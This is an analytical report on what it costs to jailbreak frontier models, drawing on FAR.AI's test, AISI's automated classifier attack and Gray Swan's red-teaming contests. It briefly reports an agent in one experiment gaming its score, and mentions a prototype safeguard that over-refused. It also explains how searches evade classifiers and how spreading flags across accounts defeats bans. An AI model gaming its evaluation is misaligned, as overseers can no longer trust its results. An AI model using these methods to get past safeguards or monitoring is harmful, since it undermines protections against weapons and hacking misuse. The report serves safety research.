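A candidate's pass weight is its chance of passing the screen multiplied by its chance of passing the full test. The weights add up to the expected number of successes in the whole pool, so dividing the number of candidates by this sum gives the number an attacker can expect to try per success. The weights rise steeply near the passing threshold, partly because the formula penalizes borderline candidates. A candidate that worked on 70% of requests in FAR.AI's data has about a 1% chance of passing the full test. That chance is about 37% for a candidate that worked on 75% of requests and about 97% for one that worked on 80%.

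The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful candidates share techniques. It equals 1 if they share none. If the pool contained two equally good jailbreaks and half of all the techniques they used appeared in both, the factor would be 1.5.

In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.02, 10% of candidates pass the screen, the pool has 1,000 candidates with summed weights of 20, and the redundancy factor is 1.5. The average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the attacker expects to try 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 candidates. The cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the cost would be about $155.

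The redundancy factor is hard to justify as part of what an attacker would actually pay. If 20 successes are scattered at random among 1,000 candidates, an attacker will need about 50 tries to reach one, however similar the 20 are, so the attacker in the example would spend about $17.50. The factor makes more sense as a warning that other attackers' pools may lack the one idea that works.

Timm and colleagues report that the modelled cost falls as the success rate required for a "universal" jailbreak rises from 60% to 90%, although a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. One reason is that very high success rates take fewer attempts to confirm. With the same ten-point margin, K is 142 for a 60% threshold and 25 for a 90% threshold.

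These choices strongly affect the dollar estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's median cost across the five fields ranges from $285 to about $3,300, depending on how many screening attempts the attacker makes. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates, because Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest at every setting FAR.AI tried.

### Costs by field

The table gives the modelled cost for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who runs the full test on every candidate.

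| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
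| Claude Fable 5, either | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Which field is a model's weakest can depend on whether average or modelled costs are used. In the launch post, FAR.AI calls hacking Grok 4.5's weakest field, at an average cost of $24. In the modelled costs, hacking is the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken, at $206.

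The redundancy factor is a likely reason. Screening cuts Grok's hacking cost from $954 to $206. This implies about 22 attempts per candidate instead of 103, and so a pass rate of about 15% at the screen. The same calculation for chemical weapons gives about 7%. Hacking therefore probably had more successes, which lowers the average cost, but those successes may also have been more alike, which raises the modelled cost. Longer, more expensive answers could also have contributed.

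Biology was the only field in which random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, and the only one in which all four companies blocked most requests sent without a jailbreak before the model began to answer. Timm and colleagues measured this by sending each request ten times. Google's system blocked at least 97% of biology requests and no more than 3% in any other field. SpaceXAI's blocked over 80% of biology requests.

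This pattern suggests that blocking aimed at one field can stop common attacks on a model that is otherwise easy to break. The 30-fold difference that the UK AI Security Institute found between biology and other requests suggests the same. But FAR.AI's evidence is indirect, because FAR.AI measured the blocking on plain requests rather than disguised ones.

Blocking rates do not explain all the results. OpenAI's system stopped fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests, yet FAR.AI found no chemical jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the protection must have come from the model's training or from checks on its answers. SpaceXAI's system blocked 39% of chemical requests, yet Grok 4.5's lowest modelled jailbreak cost was for chemical weapons.

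Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries, including seven about radiological and nuclear weapons. The other three models answered two in total.

### The "more than $14,200" bound

When a search finds nothing, the summed weights are close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with 3, following the zero-finds bound. With 1,000 candidates, an attacker should therefore expect to try at least about 333.

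The other terms in the formula still depend on the model, the field and the attacker. Yet FAR.AI gives the same estimate, $14,200, in all 12 cases where no universal jailbreak was found, across four models with different prices and whether or not the attacker screens candidates. Where almost nothing passes the screen, an attacker who screens makes about eight attempts per candidate, or 2,670 in total, so each attempt would have to cost about $5.30. An attacker who skips the screen makes 103 attempts per candidate, or about 34,000 in total, so each would have to cost about 41 cents, but the same model cannot have both prices.

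Timm and colleagues do not explain why the figures are identical. The bound stays between $13,900 and $14,200 as the number of screening attempts varies from 0 to 30. That would make sense if the calculation used one price for all models and assumed that nearly every candidate passed the screen, but they do not say whether it did.

FAR.AI's spending on Grok 4.5 suggests that the bound is too high for at least that model. The random search found 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, for a total of about $3,650. Its first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so an attempt cost at most about 9 cents on average. At that price, the formula gives a bound for biology of about $3,100 without screening. With screening, the bound could be as low as $240, close to the $206 cost of Grok's hacking jailbreaks.

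According to the launch post, the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. That claim compares $58 with the doubtful bound, but the success counts support it better. None of the expert's 500 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests a success rate below about 0.6% for attacks chosen this way. The rate on Grok 4.5 was 77%, at least 128 times as high. For random combinations, the ratio is at least 21.

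Even a correct bound would apply only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100, at less than a third of the average cost.

The bound also covers only fixed attacks built from FAR.AI's techniques. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on GPT-5.5, although in April the UK AI Security Institute had broken its hacking safeguards in about six hours. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, that is about $750 of labour, plus tools and query charges. A skilled attacker with other methods could therefore spend far less than $14,200 to jailbreak a model that passes FAR.AI's test.

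### Costs and attacks outside the estimate

The low figures leave out the labour of building the toolkit. If that took 200 hours at $125 an hour, it would cost $25,000, over 400 times the $58 average for Grok 4.5. An attacker might not need the toolkit, though. According to the launch post, a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine. The formula also leaves out banned accounts.

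FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues write that these attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

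The automated grader was another source of error. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check it, and found that it wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that got all 72 requests answered would score about 55 on average, just above the required 54, and would fall short about a third of the time. FAR.AI may therefore have missed some universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the true costs may be lower than its estimates.

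The problem could be worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes. If it missed the same share for every attack, a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 48 and would reach 54 only about 8% of the time. The lack of biology jailbreaks would then be weak evidence of good protection.

That is probably too pessimistic. The same grader recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so it can detect strong ones. It may mostly miss borderline answers, which weaker attacks produce more often. FAR.AI also chose about two-thirds of the 600 answers to balance passes and failures, so the miss rate could be quite different in another mix.

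Nobody has measured the miss rate on the best-defended models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The check included 100 answers from each, but after a second review the labellers found no successful attacks among them. All the missed successes came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI did not measure how many harmless questions each system refuses. Claude Fable 5's safeguards correctly blocked every plain request in all five fields, but a company can also get a good score by blocking too much, as Anthropic's 2024 prototype did. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The index also tests whether refusals survive common attacks.

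### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used its test to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of the listed techniques, alone or in easily found combinations, can reliably get useful help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. FAR.AI intends the standard to be achievable with defences that other developers have already publicly described and deployed. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

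The standard is better at identifying weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones. Timm and colleagues say a model may meet it and still be insecure, because the list leaves out many attacks and other kinds of harm. FAR.AI also shares its full results with the companies, so a model could pass later because its developer blocked the listed attacks. That would still be an improvement, since those are the attacks an amateur is most likely to find.

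Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, citing Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent that July. The results fit this explanation, since only these two companies' models withstood the attacks. But the test compares finished products from companies that differ in many ways. It includes no model with its classifiers switched off and none from before 2025, so it cannot show how much the classifiers raised the cost of a jailbreak.

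### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Two months earlier, FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and measured the attacker's time instead of query charges. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports three attacks. DeepSeek refused every harmful request when the researchers asked plainly, but each attack succeeded on more than 99% of requests across CBRN weapons, hacking and terrorism.

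| Attack | Attacker's time | Labour at $125 an hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, reused unchanged | 15 minutes | $31 | 100% |
| First new attack | 45 minutes | $94 | 99.6% |
| Second new attack | 150 minutes | $313 | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak had already circulated on social media for use against an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the 15 minutes cover only the time spent reusing it. The two longer times are a better guide to the cost of a new attack, although specialists in breaking safeguards did the work. All three times are in the same range as the 20 minutes the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed for an open-weight model.

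Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked the old jailbreak. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the requests and rubrics for its four-model test.

### Newer models and other rankings

The four-model comparison dates from July 2026, and developers have released newer models since. A security vendor's monthly ranking initially agreed with FAR.AI's comparison. In August, F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7, third. If that reflects better safeguards, SpaceXAI has since reduced the weakness behind FAR.AI's $58 estimate, but F5's ranking does not measure the cost of a universal jailbreak.

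Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for models released in November 2026. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, made in one message or several, gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Average attempts per success (chemical, biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 18, 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 43, 30 |
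| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 71, 34 |

Google's model is still easier to break than OpenAI's, but the chance of a break per attempt is only about two to four times as high. Google may still be far behind on universal jailbreaks, because the chance of a break per attempt is a poor measure of how hard they are to find. Suppose 1,000 attacks have an average success rate of 5%. If 50 of them work on every request and the rest never work, a universal jailbreak is easy to find. If each attack works on a different 5% of requests, none is universal. The tracker would give a model the same score in both cases.

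All three models were slightly weaker on biology than on chemistry in Gray Swan's tests, whereas biology was the best-protected field in FAR.AI's tests. The two organisations used different models, requests and attacks, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Gray Swan collects many of its attacks from public competitions, where people adapt to the model they are attacking. These attacks may get past filters that stop FAR.AI's fixed attacks.

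Skill also varies widely among competition participants. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, or once every 36 messages. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. The break rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so each break of GPT-6.1 Terra took 38 times as many messages on average.

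Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes across 19 challenges since September 2024, for 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents per conversation, successful or not. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the largest contest, a $300,000 competition that ran until early November and involved a different kind of attack. Participants had to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. Such an attack endangers the agent's user and need not produce any weapons information.

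Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that some Chinese open models broke within minutes in the first competition, in September 2024. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson says that companies have since made their models much more robust and that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. His account is an informed recollection without measured times, and his company works for several of the developers. His account also concerns single forbidden answers rather than universal jailbreaks.

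## What an automated attack costs to build and run

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks in two guarded systems, for $330 and $210 in query charges. Those charges are a very small part of the full cost. AISI's specialists spent months developing the search, used a separate jailbreak to get past the main model's own training, and worked from accounts exempt from bans. On plausible assumptions, an attacker starting from nothing would spend more than $100,000 on labour and replacement accounts. Anyone who obtained the finished software would avoid most of the labour cost, and replacing banned accounts would then be the main expense.

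### Earlier automated attacks

Researchers had automated jailbreaking well before companies added classifiers, and they reported very low costs. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao and colleagues, 2023) and *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models in One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan and colleagues, 2024) state theirs in their titles. At two cents a query, twenty queries cost 40 cents. At an assumed $2 an hour, a minute on a GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) costs about three cents. Both figures are for a single forbidden answer, so they don't measure the cost of a universal jailbreak.

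These methods did not work against classifier-guarded systems. Most needed more information about the target's reactions than a guarded commercial product reveals. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), who describe AISI's attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, knew of no earlier automated attack that had found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in either system they tested. People had found the few known jailbreaks, sometimes with help from software.

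### What the two searches cost

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard attacked | Constitutional Classifiers | Input classifier |
| Version tested | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Query charges | $330 | $210 |
| Average share of harmful detail | 25.5%, or 68% with simple further prompting | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with further prompting | 94.3% |

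A query cost about 0.05 cents on Claude and 0.03 cents on GPT-5. At two cents per query, the Claude search would have cost $13,200. AISI chose Sonnet 4.5 over Claude Opus 4.5 because Anthropic's classifiers guarded both and Sonnet was faster and cheaper. The cost of an attack therefore depends heavily on the price of the cheapest model behind a classifier, which is unrelated to the classifier's strength.

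The number of queries is a better guide to a defense's strength. Davies and colleagues also attacked a simple classifier they made by prompting a small general-purpose model. That attack took 25,000 to 30,000 queries, and the attacks on the commercial systems took roughly 22 to 32 times as many. The comparison is only rough because the test questions also differed.

Human testers have needed fewer queries than the automated search. In Anthropic's bounties, they found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers, or one per 174,000. The automated search used nearly four times as many on a different version of the classifiers, but nobody had to write its queries.

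AISI tested with questions that were not used in the search and scored the answers against a rubric of technical details. The averages exclude attempts that returned nothing, so they overstate what a typical attempt yielded. Anthropic supplied the questions for Claude and AISI wrote those for GPT-5, so the scores can't be used to compare the two systems. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

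Using a finished jailbreak adds little to the total cost. Asking 100 questions 50 times each takes 5,000 queries, less than 1% of the number used in the Claude search.

The $330 probably doesn't apply to the newest of the four classifier systems Anthropic has compared. In December 2025, Anthropic was still running that system in the background on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so AISI most likely attacked an earlier design in November. The $210 covers only GPT-5's input classifier.

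### The cost of building the search

AISI's announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, says the work took months of research and development but not how many people took part. At 1,700 hours a year and Schneier's $125 an hour, one expert working for three months would cost about $53,000. All six of the paper's authors working full time for the same period would cost about $319,000. On these estimates, development cost between 160 and 970 times as much as the Claude queries.

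The search defeats only the classifiers. To stop the main model from refusing, AISI used a simple jailbreak that a person had found. AISI describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers, but doesn't say how many hours they take. Its earlier tests give some indication, since its experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one well-guarded model for requests outside biology. At the same rate, ten minutes costs about $20 and a full working day about $1,000.

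Publication probably lowered the development cost for others, but not by much. AISI withheld its code, the attack text and some details of the method. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. Four weeks of that work would cost about $16,000. Davies and colleagues watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper alone, and concluded that this took substantial further research and development.

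Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. The hypothetical lone attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has a budget of less than $30,000, which would not cover even the lower estimate for original development. That might pay for reproducing the attack, if the attacker were as skilled as the company's researcher and had similar help.

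### How bans change the sum

A search that sends hundreds of thousands of queries triggers a large number of flags. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, but on ordinary accounts the attacker would have to keep replacing them:

accounts needed = flagged queries ÷ flags allowed before a ban

If half of the 660,000 Claude queries triggered a flag and the developer banned each account after 100 flags, the search would use up 330,000 ÷ 100 = 3,300 accounts. At the $30 per account assumed in the opening worked example, those accounts would cost $99,000, or 300 times the query charges. They would cost $990,000 if the ban came after ten flags and $9,900 if it came after 1,000.

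The full cost of a first universal jailbreak would then look like this:

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the search | One to six experts for three months | $53,000–$319,000 |
| Jailbreak for the main model | Ten minutes to one day | $20–$1,000 |
| Query charges | As reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $330 |
| Replacement accounts | 3,300 at $30 each | $99,000 |
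| Total | | About $152,000–$419,000 |

Only the query charges were measured. The account figure is the least certain because AISI did not publish the number of flags, and neither company publishes a fixed number that leads to a ban.

How quickly a ban takes effect can matter more than how many flags trigger it. If the GPT-5 search ran continuously through 6 and 7 November, it sent about 16,700 queries an hour. With half of them flagged, a single account would reach 100 flags in under a minute. If the ban took effect an hour later, the account would have triggered about 8,300 flags, and the search would need only 48 accounts, at a cost of $1,440. Limits on how fast one account can send queries would increase the number of accounts needed.

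Anthropic received 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals. These figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't measure how quickly Anthropic catches someone searching for a jailbreak.

### Monitoring across many requests

Davies and colleagues expect it to be hard to stop this kind of search with better classifiers alone. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately can block hundreds of thousands of attempts and still miss the one that works. The stream of blocked attempts is much easier to notice than the final jailbreak, so they recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. They add that changes to how a system handles single exchanges could still make the search slower and more complicated.

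Counting flags per account is only a partial solution. An attacker could spread 330,000 flags across 66,000 accounts, so that each account triggered only five. At $30 each, those accounts would cost nearly $2 million, but stolen ones might be much cheaper. To catch such an attacker, the developer has to recognise that the same person or group controls all the accounts.

AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it with AISI's help and developed specific countermeasures, which they have not described in detail. They have since extended monitoring to business customers whose data they previously did not keep.

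Anthropic now keeps the prompts and answers of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* dates the policy from 9 June 2026 and explains that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. Many customers in regulated industries objected. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, a version in which customers store the data themselves and Anthropic's software checks it for misuse across sessions and accounts, including signs of stolen credentials. Until that version is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 without any retention, so the longer-term checks don't cover their traffic.

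OpenAI took a similar step in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews automated checks across related interactions for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep. The reasons it gives include repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. The existing checks for those customers had examined each interaction separately.

A ban is also no longer the only penalty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI may monitor an account that reaches a risk threshold more closely, block it more strictly or reduce its access before suspending it. OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-6 Astra, to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users identified as potentially high-risk. A flagged attacker may therefore waste many queries on a model that has become harder to jailbreak for them than for other users.

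Neither company has reported how much these changes raise the cost of an automated search. An informative test would be to repeat AISI's search on ordinary accounts and count how many accounts the developer closes before the search succeeds.

### Developers' own automated searches

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in its own models. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is more than $700,000, about 2,100 times AISI's query charges for Claude. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers many searches with several methods, while AISI's covers one successful search with a method it had already developed.

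With the best jailbreak that OpenAI's search found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks while its safeguards were on. After further fixes, it solved none with that jailbreak. This shows that OpenAI stopped that attack, but gives little information about attacks its search missed.

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their own tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Despite a very large computing budget, there were evidently still weaknesses that skilled people with inside information could find quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's success against FAR.AI's random search over known techniques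 is therefore limited evidence of its security.

### Reuse, leaks and AI agents

An attacker who uses the same software repeatedly can spread its development cost over every jailbreak it finds:

cost per jailbreak = (development cost ÷ number of jailbreaks) + cost of each search

With $53,000 of development and $330 of queries per jailbreak, one jailbreak costs about $53,000, ten cost about $5,600 each and a hundred cost about $860 each. The cost of replacing accounts does not fall this way, because every new search triggers new flags. At $99,000 of accounts per search, the hundredth jailbreak would cost nearly as much as the first, excluding development, so enforcement matters most against attackers who already have the tool.

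Some evidence suggests that the method can be reused on newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the method got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This suggests that improvements to the classifier had not stopped the method by the time of the test. The test scored individual exchanges, so it could not show whether monitoring across requests would have caught the search.

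A leaked jailbreak that works triggers few flags but is useful only until the developer blocks it. Someone who obtains leaked search software can look for another jailbreak after each fix, but has to pay for queries and accounts. CNAS's proposed severity assessment similarly treats publishing a jailbreak prompt as wider diffusion than publishing the technique behind it. On Anthropic's draft scale, a leak could move a jailbreak from the lowest score for ease of discovery to the highest.

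AI agents may also reduce the cost of developing new attacks. *Claudini* provides the most direct evidence from 2026, in an experiment that gave agents more than 30 published attack methods and let them write and test improvements without help. The target was an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 CBRN requests, while the best methods from two separate agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

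Each development run tried 100 versions of the attack on a reduced budget, and the 100 trials together used about a third as much computing as one full-size attack. This figure excludes the cost of running the agent, which the paper does not report. The agent also needed some supervision. In one run, it stopped producing useful ideas after about 95 versions and started gaming its score.

Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning methods people had already published, and they did much worse when the researchers gave them only one method to start from, even with internet access. The paper suggests that a better setup might produce more original ideas, and developers have released stronger models since. For now, this is good evidence that agents can cheaply improve an existing collection of attacks. It is much weaker evidence that they could replace AISI's months of development,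 because the agents had full access to the internals of open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers that access to their own models.

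## How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model less capable. In a test of Claude Opus 4, one attack cut accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%. Newer models lose much less. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the strongest model it tested lost an average of 7.7% of its accuracy across 28 jailbreaks, and about 2% under the best attack on its classifiers. For such models, lost ability adds little to the cost of getting a correct answer to a single question. The loss may be much larger on long tasks, and a novice may be unable to use even a correct answer.

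### The jailbreak tax

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that jailbreaks which make a guarded model more willing to answer forbidden questions tend to make an unguarded model worse at answering them. Most earlier automated graders missed this problem and gave high scores to models that were willing to answer but couldn't answer well.

The loss of ability is hard to measure on real weapons questions, because few people can judge the answers and researchers rarely have an unguarded version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or retrained three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to refuse biology or maths questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things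 like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. They then used eight attacks to get past the refusals and marked the answers.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect the tax. The medium-sized Llama model originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of 91%, which reduced accuracy to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. A control that reversed the instruction to refuse also preserved accuracy, so the attacks caused the loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time,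 but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced the model's ability, so an attack's success rate is a poor guide to the quality of the answers. They also found that larger models kept no more of their ability than smaller ones.

Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks similar to those that had beaten Anthropic's separate classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could develop jailbreaks that reduced the model's ability less.

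These scores understate how much ability the model lost, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed 56% of the model's accuracy but about 85% of its advantage over guessing. The second removed 34% of its accuracy and about half of its advantage over guessing.

### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Daniel Zhu and three colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether jailbreaks still make newer models less capable. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, including one model at two settings. Fifteen of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty, and five came from red-teaming organisations. The other eight came from published work, including AISI's automated attack.

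The five multiple-choice tests were GPQA Diamond and four sets of biology questions on biosecurity knowledge, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy with one.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | DNA cloning | Average share of accuracy lost, all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33% |
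| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 8% |

DNA cloning accounts for nearly two-thirds of the loss in the last row. On the other four tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost about 3.5% on average. The difference between models is larger after adjusting for guessing. On GPQA, Haiku 4.5 lost about 64% of its advantage over guessing, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost about 8%.

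Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on average on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. On these tests, an attacker would therefore lose more ability by switching to the weaker model than by jailbreaking the stronger one.

This result does not necessarily contradict the 2025 finding that larger models did no better. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% on the biosecurity questions without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, scored 82.2%. The improvement may appear only in models stronger than those Nikolić and colleagues tested. The choice of attacks could also explain part of the difference, since the newer study's 28 jailbreaks did not include the most damaging ones from 2025.

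Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways and reported the best-scoring way for each jailbreak and test. A real attacker has no answer key, so they would not know which way was best. No single way came first more than about 20% of the time, and using only one would have lowered scores by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best-scoring way for the models without a jailbreak, so it is unclear whether their method understates how much ability a jailbreak removes.

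Jailbroken models seem to lose more ability on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, which mostly test recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it is based on only five tests.

The loss was much larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The agent often stopped following the jailbreak partway through, which a live monitor would probably have caught. A skilled attacker might also adapt the jailbreaks better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the size of the loss, but a good reason not to apply the 8% figure to long projects.

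### Evading classifiers without losing ability

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average tax comes largely from attacks that nobody could use on the guarded product. Zhu and colleagues therefore also put each jailbreak through the classifier test used for AISI's attack, on the same three guarded models.

| Jailbreak | Prompts not blocked | Accuracy lost |
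|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated attack | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Some complex jailbreaks | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the rest | Close to none | Varied widely |

The test used only 25 prompts, so these rates are approximate. A result of 92% means 23 prompts got through, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 74% to 99%.

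Most attackers faced a trade-off between evading the classifiers and keeping the model's ability, but AISI's attack largely avoided it. Making that attack more evasive did not make the model lose more ability. Across 135 versions from one search, the classifier's score had almost no correlation with the accuracy Sonnet 4.5 lost on GPQA (r = −0.07). Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on lost ability as a safeguard unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

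The study measured ability on harmless questions and assumed that the result carries over to harmful ones. That may not fully hold, since in AISI's own test the attack on Sonnet 4.5 obtained only part of the harmful detail in the rubric. The model may have left out details it could still provide, and a test on harmless questions would not detect that.

### The cost of a useful answer

An attacker who pays for a search wants correct answers, so the cost of each one depends on how much ability the jailbreak preserves:

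cost per useful answer = (search cost ÷ answers obtained) ÷ share of answers that are correct

Suppose a jailbreak supplies 100 answers and the attacker's time is worth $125 an hour. The search takes either 27 hours ($3,375), as it did against Anthropic's separate classifiers, or 100 hours ($12,500), as it did against the exchange classifier. Anthropic has not published how much ability those jailbreaks preserved, so the table uses the accuracy figures from the Claude Opus 4 test. The last column adds an hour of expert time to check each answer.

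| Hypothetical jailbreak | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer | Cost with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, heavy damage | 32.3% | $104 | $491 |
| 27 hours, moderate damage | 49% | $69 | $324 |
| 27 hours, no damage | 74.2% | $45 | $214 |
| 100 hours, no damage | 74.2% | $168 | $337 |

If the attacker can recognise correct answers at no cost, the quick jailbreak that heavily damages the model's ability costs less than the slow one that leaves it intact, at $104 compared with $168. If every answer takes an hour to check, the slow jailbreak costs less, at $337 compared with $491. The value of an intact model therefore depends on how hard it is to spot mistakes.

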